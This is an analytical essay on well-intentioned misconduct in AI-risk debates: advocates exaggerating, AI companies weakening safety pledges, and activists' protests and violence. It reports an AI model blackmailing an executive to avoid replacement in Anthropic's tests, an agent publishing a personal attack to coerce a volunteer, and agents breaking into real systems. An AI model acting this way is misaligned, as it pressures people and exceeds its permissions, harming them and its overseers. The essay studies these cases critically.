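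The minimum-wage example suggests judging a speaker's honesty by how they answer a direct question. A supporter of scaling policies who says "I'd rather everyone stopped, but they won't" has deceived nobody, but one who wants a halt and tells a senator that only extremists want one is lying.

### Strict honesty or selective emphasis?

People who favor strict honesty argue partly that exaggeration damages trust. A senator cannot check most technical claims about AI, so he has to rely on the people who make them. If he catches one advocate exaggerating, he has reason to discount the next warning, even if it is accurate and comes from someone else.

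*Let the lie come into the world* also argues that an audience has a right to make its own decision. It gives the example of someone who steals from a bank and hands the money to a friend, saying he won it at poker. The friend may be better off, but he has lost the chance to refuse stolen money. Similarly, a senator who is given an inflated estimate of the risk of catastrophe cannot properly weigh AI against war or disease. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?* on Astral Codex Ten, also rejects spreading misinformation for a good end.

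Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that candor is also more effective. In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he criticizes people who fear extinction but talk instead about dangers they consider more palatable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He thinks officials are often willing to hear the real concern, and that substituting another one confuses them and makes them suspicious. His evidence comes largely from his own conversations with officials.

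The best argument for selective emphasis is that nobody can say everything in a short meeting. An advocate who fears both extinction and biological weapons says nothing false by discussing only the weapons with a defense committee, which can do something about them. A resulting law might reduce both dangers.

One of Soares's critics illustrated this with SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The critic argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and even less likely to pass. Soares replied that he would have written the bill explicitly around the threat of extinction. He remembered thinking at the time that doing so would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

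Blunt warnings can also mislead. Another participant, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25 percent, said they could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. Their view takes longer to explain, and a bold slogan would misrepresent it.

Selective emphasis is easiest to defend when the advocate publishes her full views and answers questions truthfully. Her colleagues may not insist that she do this, since Mueller and Skitka found that people with strong moral convictions are more tolerant of lies told for a cause they share.

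### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, each model played "Alex", a program that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. The model then read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive was about to replace Alex with a model that shared the company's new aims, and that the executive was having an affair.

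The researchers also removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 15 percent of runs and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none, although a small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12 percent. No model misbehaved when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals.

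The headline of Nolan's 2025 Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave the highest figure. The article also reported Anthropic's statement that a separate scenario, in which models could let the executive die, was "extremely contrived". Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* reported that Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, and Sacks gave conflicting accounts on television in April 2026. The table shows whether the main claims are accurate.

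| Claim | Who made it | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models blackmail up to 96% of the time when threatened | Fortune's headline | Correct as a maximum, but rates started at zero and the scenario left no honest way out |
| Every model "burrowed into systems" it had no permission to enter | Atkins | Wrong about the blackmail test; the researchers gave the models access to the email |
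| Researchers reworked the prompt more than 200 times | Sacks | Roughly right |
| The model was following "a form of instruction" | Sacks | Misleading; nobody told it to blackmail, and models often disobeyed orders not to do such things |
| Nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild" | Sacks | Doubtful by the time he said it |

Sacks had a point about the prompts. Zvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said he had gone through "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude. The prompt also asked the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, which is a strong hint. But Lynch said he was shocked when the same prompts worked on other companies' models, so the behavior was not just a quirk of Claude.

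Anthropic (2026) describes a real case from February 2026, two months before Sacks spoke. An AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software project. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was attempted coercion but not blackmail, because the agent carried out the attack instead of threatening it.

Anthropic wanted the test to have an effect. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Wanting that is not in itself strategic exaggeration. The researchers explained in the company's report how they had cornered the models, said they knew of no real cases at the time, and released the code. This is close to what Schneider recommended, and it has the same weakness, because people repeat the number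 more widely than the caveats.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests as evidence of what models can do, as opposed to what they usually do. Citing the 96 percent figure as a measure of everyday risk goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic later reported that changes to its training had substantially reduced the behavior. It would have had little reason to report this if it only wanted to spread fear, but it did have a good commercial reason, because it sells the models.

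### Distortion by opponents of regulation

Opponents of AI regulation also misstate facts to their advantage. In 2024 some investors claimed that SB 1047 could send AI developers to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Under the version they were attacking, developers could face perjury charges only for knowingly lying to the state about safety.

Whether this was strategic exaggeration depends on what the speakers believed. An investor who had read the bill carefully has less excuse than one who erred by relying on someone else's summary. Similarly, Sacks may have used "a form of instruction" to mean that the scenario pushed the model toward blackmail, which is true, but viewers could easily have concluded that the researchers had asked the model to do it.

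### Why a startling claim may be sincere

Someone who makes an extreme prediction about AI may not be exaggerating. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

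Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

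Company leaders were the main exception, but they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters have not always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, with one large underestimate on a test of hacking skills.

Todd's results show that a claim can sound absurd to most informed people and still be sincere and correct. They do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, because he scored predictions about what AI can do and how much money it makes. To detect exaggeration, we have to compare what people say in public with what they say in private, or with what they do when a false belief would leave them worse off.

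### What overstated warnings do to trust

Research on other dangers partly supports the worry about trust. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously. Those forecasters were not exaggerating, so people can stop heeding even honest warnings if the danger repeatedly fails to appear. In 2023 the Pew Research Center interviewed 32 Americans who saw little urgency in climate change, and some said that talk of a crisis made them more suspicious. But they were already skeptical, and interviews cannot show that such talk caused their suspicion.

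Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than advocates may fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. People trusted scientists more when the prediction came with both a best and a worst case, but not when it came with only a worst case.

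That benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. None of these studies concerned AI, but the last result may apply to it. Nobody can put firm limits on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and an advocate who admits this may lose the trust she would have gained by giving a confident range. She therefore has a reason to sound more certain than she is.

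## AI companies that say they exist to prevent catastrophe

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that careful people should build powerful AI because otherwise careless people will. In February 2026 Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. This is the clearest case of belief in the mission leading a company to weaken a commitment. Ordinary commercial motives explain most of the companies' other questionable conduct at least as well as the mission does, and in several cases nobody appealed to the mission.

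### The argument for building it first

People who distrusted the leading AI developers have repeatedly founded competitors to them. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. Several of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

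The argument has four premises, and each could excuse something different.

| Premise | Main objection | What it could excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever one company does | Governments could prevent it, and every company that joins makes it more likely | Taking part; dropping a promise to pause, since pausing would change nothing |
| Careful developers make AI less dangerous | Nobody yet knows how to make it safe, so care may not be enough | Little by itself |
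| This company is one of the careful ones | Companies are poor judges of themselves, and money can change them | Asking for trust instead of accepting checks |
| A careful company can do much good only near the front | Being ahead makes everyone else hurry | Almost anything that would otherwise cost time or money |

The premise about staying near the front can excuse the most wrongdoing. If the world is safer with this company ahead, a slow safety test or an awkward disclosure starts to look like a danger to everyone. But the argument depends on the company being careful, so it fails if the company gives up its safeguards to stay ahead. That requirement does less to rule out copyright infringement, which doesn't make a model more dangerous.

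Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a milder version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that rivals copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

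Whether joining the race helps depends on which of these effects is larger. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company wins and 10 percent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent. But if the extra competition adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises to about 22 percent.

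Some critics reject this kind of calculation. They say that building something that might kill everyone is wrong whatever other people are doing, just as it is wrong to murder a man even if others are already planning to. Defenders compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient, but the critics reply that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

### Coxon's resignation

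Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

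Coxon did not allege specific misconduct at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. This resembles Bandura's warning that people who already prefer a drastic option tend to overestimate the threat. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive less likely, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

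Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher, wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He said he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely.

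Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But as paddo points out, they agreed about the danger, not about what to do. Amodei wants slower progress, not a halt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argued that if companies in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. This counts against a halt limited to democracies, but it doesn't show that any particular company has to take part in developing AI. Critics think that if a company as valuable as Anthropic shut down to avoid causing extinction, it would alarm governments and its rivals' employees. Defenders expect the rivals would carry on.

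### Mission or money?

Research on well-meant misconduct suggests several predictions about companies that accept this argument. But these companies also compete for customers and investors, which would lead to most of the same behavior. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the two explanations.

| Prediction | Why expect it | What would point to the mission rather than money |
|---|---|---|
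| They loosen commitments as the race tightens | The stakes seem to justify it, and competition strengthens the temptation | They keep costly promises that don't affect the race |
| They keep secrets and defend this by the mission | People with strong convictions tolerate lies for a shared cause | They hide what would help rivals but publish embarrassing failures |
| Staff defer to trusted leaders | People assume that colleagues who joined a good cause don't need watching | Staff without shares defer as much as those with them |
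| They are reluctant to stop | People who started a project find it hard to abandon, and enormous stakes make even a small chance of success seem worth pursuing | They would step aside for a more careful rival |

If nobody invoked the mission, an act is not evidence of noble cause corruption, even if somebody may have had the mission in mind.

### Secrecy and exit agreements

In January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended secrecy by appealing to the organization's mission. He wrote to colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because openness could help someone unscrupulous, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". He had no obvious need for an excuse, since this was years before Elon Musk sued OpenAI. He seems to have sincerely worried about safety and also seen an advantage in appearing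 more open than OpenAI planned to be. OpenAI published the emails in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed with the plan.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had threatened to take departing employees' vested equity unless they promised never to criticize the company or mention the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Neither Altman nor the company defended the agreements as necessary for safety, so the agreements are better evidence of a wish to avoid criticism than of noble cause corruption.

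Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, mainly in severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said the company was removing them because using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to work free of any need to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into an ordinary profit-making company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI invoked its mission throughout, saying it could not build powerful AI for everyone's benefit without raising far more money.

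That may be true, but investors were also pressing OpenAI to restructure. Some had agreed to terms that let them take money back or invest less if it failed to do so in time. OpenAI restructured openly and negotiated the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so this was not corruption in the sense of secretly breaking rules. Critics can still call it a broken promise that the company justified partly by the need to stay ahead.

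### Anthropic's pirated books

Starting in 2021, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that the company could legally train its models on books but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books, and quoted Amodei on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, without admitting wrongdoing. It emphasized that the judge had found the training itself lawful.

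Nobody appears to have claimed that the piracy was needed to prevent a catastrophe. According to the ruling, the company pirated the books because that was quicker and easier than buying them. Meta, which has never said it exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, also downloaded pirated books to train its models, so a company can do this without such a mission.

### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that it has since removed that pledge. Anthropic said at the time, in February 2026, that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released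 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival.

These companies used the AI race to justify weaker promises, as the evidence on noble causes predicts. But they did so in public, and Anthropic had always said its policy could change. Commercial motives could also explain the weaker promises, since Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month that it dropped its pledge.

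In June, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Sloan that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that sincerely accepted the race argument would say this, but so would one that wanted to keep going and knew that no verification system existed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The same mission had now supported both dropping a pledge to pause and calling for a slowdown. Amodei was responding to new evidence, but a mission that can support either course does little to restrain the people who hold it.

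### Agents that broke into real systems

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revealed a fourth case, from January. The company had missed it in July and found it in August while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

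The public therefore learned about the January break-in about eight months late. Anthropic said it had searched the records quickly to disclose the first cases sooner, and had overlooked some records. It did not use its mission to defend the delay, so this looks like inadequate monitoring rather than noble cause corruption. After finding the fourth case, it searched about 481 million records, which suggests it was not trying to hide its failures, and it reported no other cases as serious.

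Anthropic's explanation also changed. Hall notes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July the company mostly blamed its operations, but in September it emphasized the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning. The July explanation was more flattering to a company that sells those models, but Anthropic corrected it publicly.

An outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was the first to report another incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. The institute published its report in August, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

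### Restraint

The companies have sometimes held back against their own commercial interests. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* But Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Amodei revealed a training delay at Anthropic. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up.

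A better-documented example comes from February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic kept this costly promise in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. That is roughly what we would expect from people who make exceptions for the race but otherwise keep to their principles. But the refusal also brought the company good publicity, so we can't rule out a commercial motive.

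### Boards, employees and the law

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 it used its legal power to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but it lacked the support to make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In their letter, the employees accused the board of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, so we can't tell how much they were motivated by loyalty to Altman, belief in the company or self-interest.

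Anthropic set up a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors. Its trustees own no shares, which removes one conflict of interest. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and trustees who rely on management for information can be misled, as Bitwise's board was.

Employees have been less deferential than the prediction suggests. Besides Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Many probably chose this work because they care about the danger, and that conviction can make them hard to silence.

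The law only partly protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects some employees who give such warnings, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. Companies that sell shares to the public face another check, because they must disclose their risks to investors and can be penalized for misleading them.

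Governments can also intervene directly and stop a model quickly, even if its developer disagrees. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force two Claude models offline. According to *AI #173*, officials cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. He had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. Such quick decisions may still be poorly judged, and some officials were already hostile to Anthropic.

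### METR's reviews

METR's October 2026 review shows both the value and the limits of voluntary outside checks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

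METR got much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is a good sign that METR could say so in public.

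However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't see it. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information might slow a dangerous race, but it would also protect Anthropic's lead, so the explanation is consistent with both the company's mission and its financial interests. METR was at least free to disclose the removals and describe some of what was missing.

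*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close socially to AI companies' staff and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to restrain the company. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research center with some of those staff. Its critical findings show that it is not a rubber stamp, but it is in a much weaker position than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom factories could neither choose nor pay directly. Amodei now wants the law to require AI companies to host outside evaluators. That would be a stronger check, particularly if the companies could not choose the evaluators or decide what they publish.

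## Activists who believe AI threatens human survival

People who think AI threatens human survival have mostly responded with petitions, lobbying and peaceful protest, as research on moral conviction would predict. The clearest exception is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, and the accused man's lawyer says his client was psychotic at the time. Prominent figures in the movement oppose violence, but their arguments against it have gaps. One argument depends on violence being ineffective, and another provides no way to tell when a rule has stopped applying.

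### What the evidence predicts

Research on moral conviction suggests that most believers will vote, donate, sign petitions and march. Some will excuse other people's rule-breaking without breaking rules themselves. Very few are likely to turn to violence, and those who do are more likely to have an obsessive passion for the cause, meaning that their self-worth depends on it. Whether activists commit crimes probably also depends on whether they expect those crimes to help the cause.

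Noble cause corruption gives more reason to worry, because it should grow with the stakes. But if the risk starts out tiny, it could multiply many times and still be small.

The table uses two invented figures: one adult in a million commits a politically motivated attack each year, and 100,000 people believe strongly that AI threatens human survival. For comparison, more than 100,000 people signed a 2025 statement, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence.

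| If the belief multiplies the risk by | Expected attacks a year | Believers who commit no attack that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.1 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.999% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.99% |

Even if the belief made people 100 times as likely to attack someone, only 1 in 10,000 would do so in a given year, and about 1 in 1,000 would do so in ten years. A company that treated every believer as dangerous would be wrong about nearly all of them. But ten attacks a year would be a serious problem.

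We can learn very little about the size of the effect from a single attack. One attack in a year among these 100,000 people would be statistically compatible with anything from a quarter of the ordinary risk to about 56 times that risk. The result also depends on who counts as a believer. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 46 percent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. That is about 120 million people, and at the assumed ordinary rate they would commit about 120 attacks a year for all causes combined. If all of them count as believers, one attack over AI would not be evidence that the fear makes people violent.

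### Protests, arrests and a hunger strike

AI researchers and local residents protested at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Police arrested some of the demonstrators (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superhuman AI, had earlier gone to jail for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

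A blockade comes closer to Rawls's account of civil disobedience than Uber's secret conduct does, because the protesters act openly and let the police arrest them. They don't think trespassing laws are unjust, but Rawls didn't require that, since people can't always violate the policy they oppose. It is harder to show that a blockade is a last resort while legislators are still passing laws on AI and AI companies' employees are calling for a slowdown. The protesters could reply that ordinary politics is too slow if extinction may be only a few years away, but the strength of that reply depends on their forecast.

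Four days after the share listing, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic had disclosed that month that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against this. Callender's other demands include that the company end all AI development, spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and put a notice on its products titled "AI might kill everyone". He would end the strike if any one of eight conditions were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

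A second person joined on the second day, and several others sat with Callender on Thanksgiving around a table of empty plates. Guido Reichstadter had already fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices in 2025, while another hunger strike took place outside Google DeepMind in London.

A hunger strike normally breaks no law and harms only the striker, so it is not noble cause corruption. But it could easily lead to escalation of commitment, since each day without food makes it more painful to stop with nothing gained. Callender seems to have prepared for this by announcing that the strike would also end if certain health measures got too bad or if there was a better use of the time. Setting conditions in advance should make it easier to stop, although the conditions would work better if someone else decided whether Callender had met them.

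On the tenth day of the strike, Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Advocates may believe their warnings but expect drastic measures to fail, or think such measures are wrong whatever the stakes. They may also be no braver than other people. Critics sometimes take such a gap as a sign that advocates don't really believe their warnings. Whatever the reason, the gap counts against the idea that people will do anything once they think everyone's life is at stake.

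### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors say that on April 10, 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document included a call to kill the leaders of AI companies and their investors, a list of names and addresses, and an appeal for others to join him. Fortune (2026) reports that the complaint against him quotes the document's warning of "our impending extinction".

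The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. The state charges are more serious. They include two counts of attempted murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), and he could be sentenced to between 19 years and life.

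Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had no wish to harm anyone (Newsday, 2026). She accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into one that could bring a life sentence (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not seeking this for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

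If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama attacked for a cause and stood to gain nothing. The defense's account could also be true, because a person can be psychotic and still choose a target for political reasons. Ward said Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. If so, he held the belief before he was willing to use violence, and something besides the belief must have changed. The prosecutors' announcements describe his opinions about AI, but not whether his self-worth depended on fighting it, so the case provides little evidence about obsessive passion.

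The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said he had posted about 34 messages on its forum, one of them flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong had heard that both PauseAI and Stop AI had rejected his open interest in violence. This is hearsay, and a message flagged as ambiguous falls short of an open interest in violence. If the commenter was right, the case shows that expelling people can protect a group but also ends whatever influence it had over them.

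### Two troubled groups

Police and prosecutors have linked the Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, to as many as six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead include a California landlord who had a rent dispute with members, the parents of one member, and a US Border Patrol agent who died in a shootout in Vermont.

Several members came from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people fear AI, and Ziz wrote about AI destroying the world. But Ziz also promoted militant veganism, a refusal to ever give in to threats, and an unusual theory about the two halves of the brain. Some people who knew the group think members found extreme acts easier to justify because they believed the world's fate depended on them. Others put more weight on isolation, mental illness and quarrels about money. None of the victims is known to have worked on AI, and killing them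 did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The deaths are therefore weak evidence that fear of AI leads to noble cause corruption, even if that fear helped draw people into the group.

In November 2025, Stop AI announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money, and that the founder had made statements renouncing non-violence. The group said it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. It cut off his access to its funds and warned the police and the companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

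This is the group's own account of the dispute. Even so, Stop AI's members reported a violent colleague to the companies they were trying to shut down, though the research on lies for a shared cause might lead us to expect activists to protect such a person. They probably acted partly out of fear for their own safety and the cause's reputation, and activists might find it harder to report a colleague who only exaggerated to a senator.

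### Other reasons to oppose AI

Many people who hate AI don't expect it to kill everyone. They may worry about losing their jobs, paying more for electricity, living next to a data center or having a company train models on their work. Counting all "anti-AI" attacks together would exaggerate the violence linked to fear of extinction.

Experts say that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive contributes to anti-technology extremism because it can leave people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). This is plausible for any of these grievances, but the survey on confrontational protest by Uysal and colleagues casts some doubt on whether desperation is the main reason people turn to riskier tactics.

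The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory has studied moral opposition to AI, says that only a minority of people, though a loud one, treat AI as a moral issue. He makes this point in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). De Mello accepts that absolute moral opposition to AI could be reasonable but asks whether it is.

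This minority need not be the people who fear extinction. An illustrator may think AI-generated pictures are wrong even if they never hurt anyone, while an engineer may put the chance of extinction at 20 percent but treat the risk as a technical problem. To test whether the moral mandate effect applies to activists like Callender, researchers would have to measure fear of extinction and moral conviction separately in the same people.

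### Yudkowsky's argument that violence would not work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades. After the attack on Altman's home, he published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He wants a treaty that would keep all the specialized chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. He admits that this means using force, and in 2023 he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. But he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying a known law from violence that could come from anyone.

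Yudkowsky's case against unlawful violence is mainly practical. He argues that superhuman AI built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to work in every country. If an executive died or a company closed, others would take over the work and buy the chips. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the victims, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Violence would also reduce public support for the movement. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

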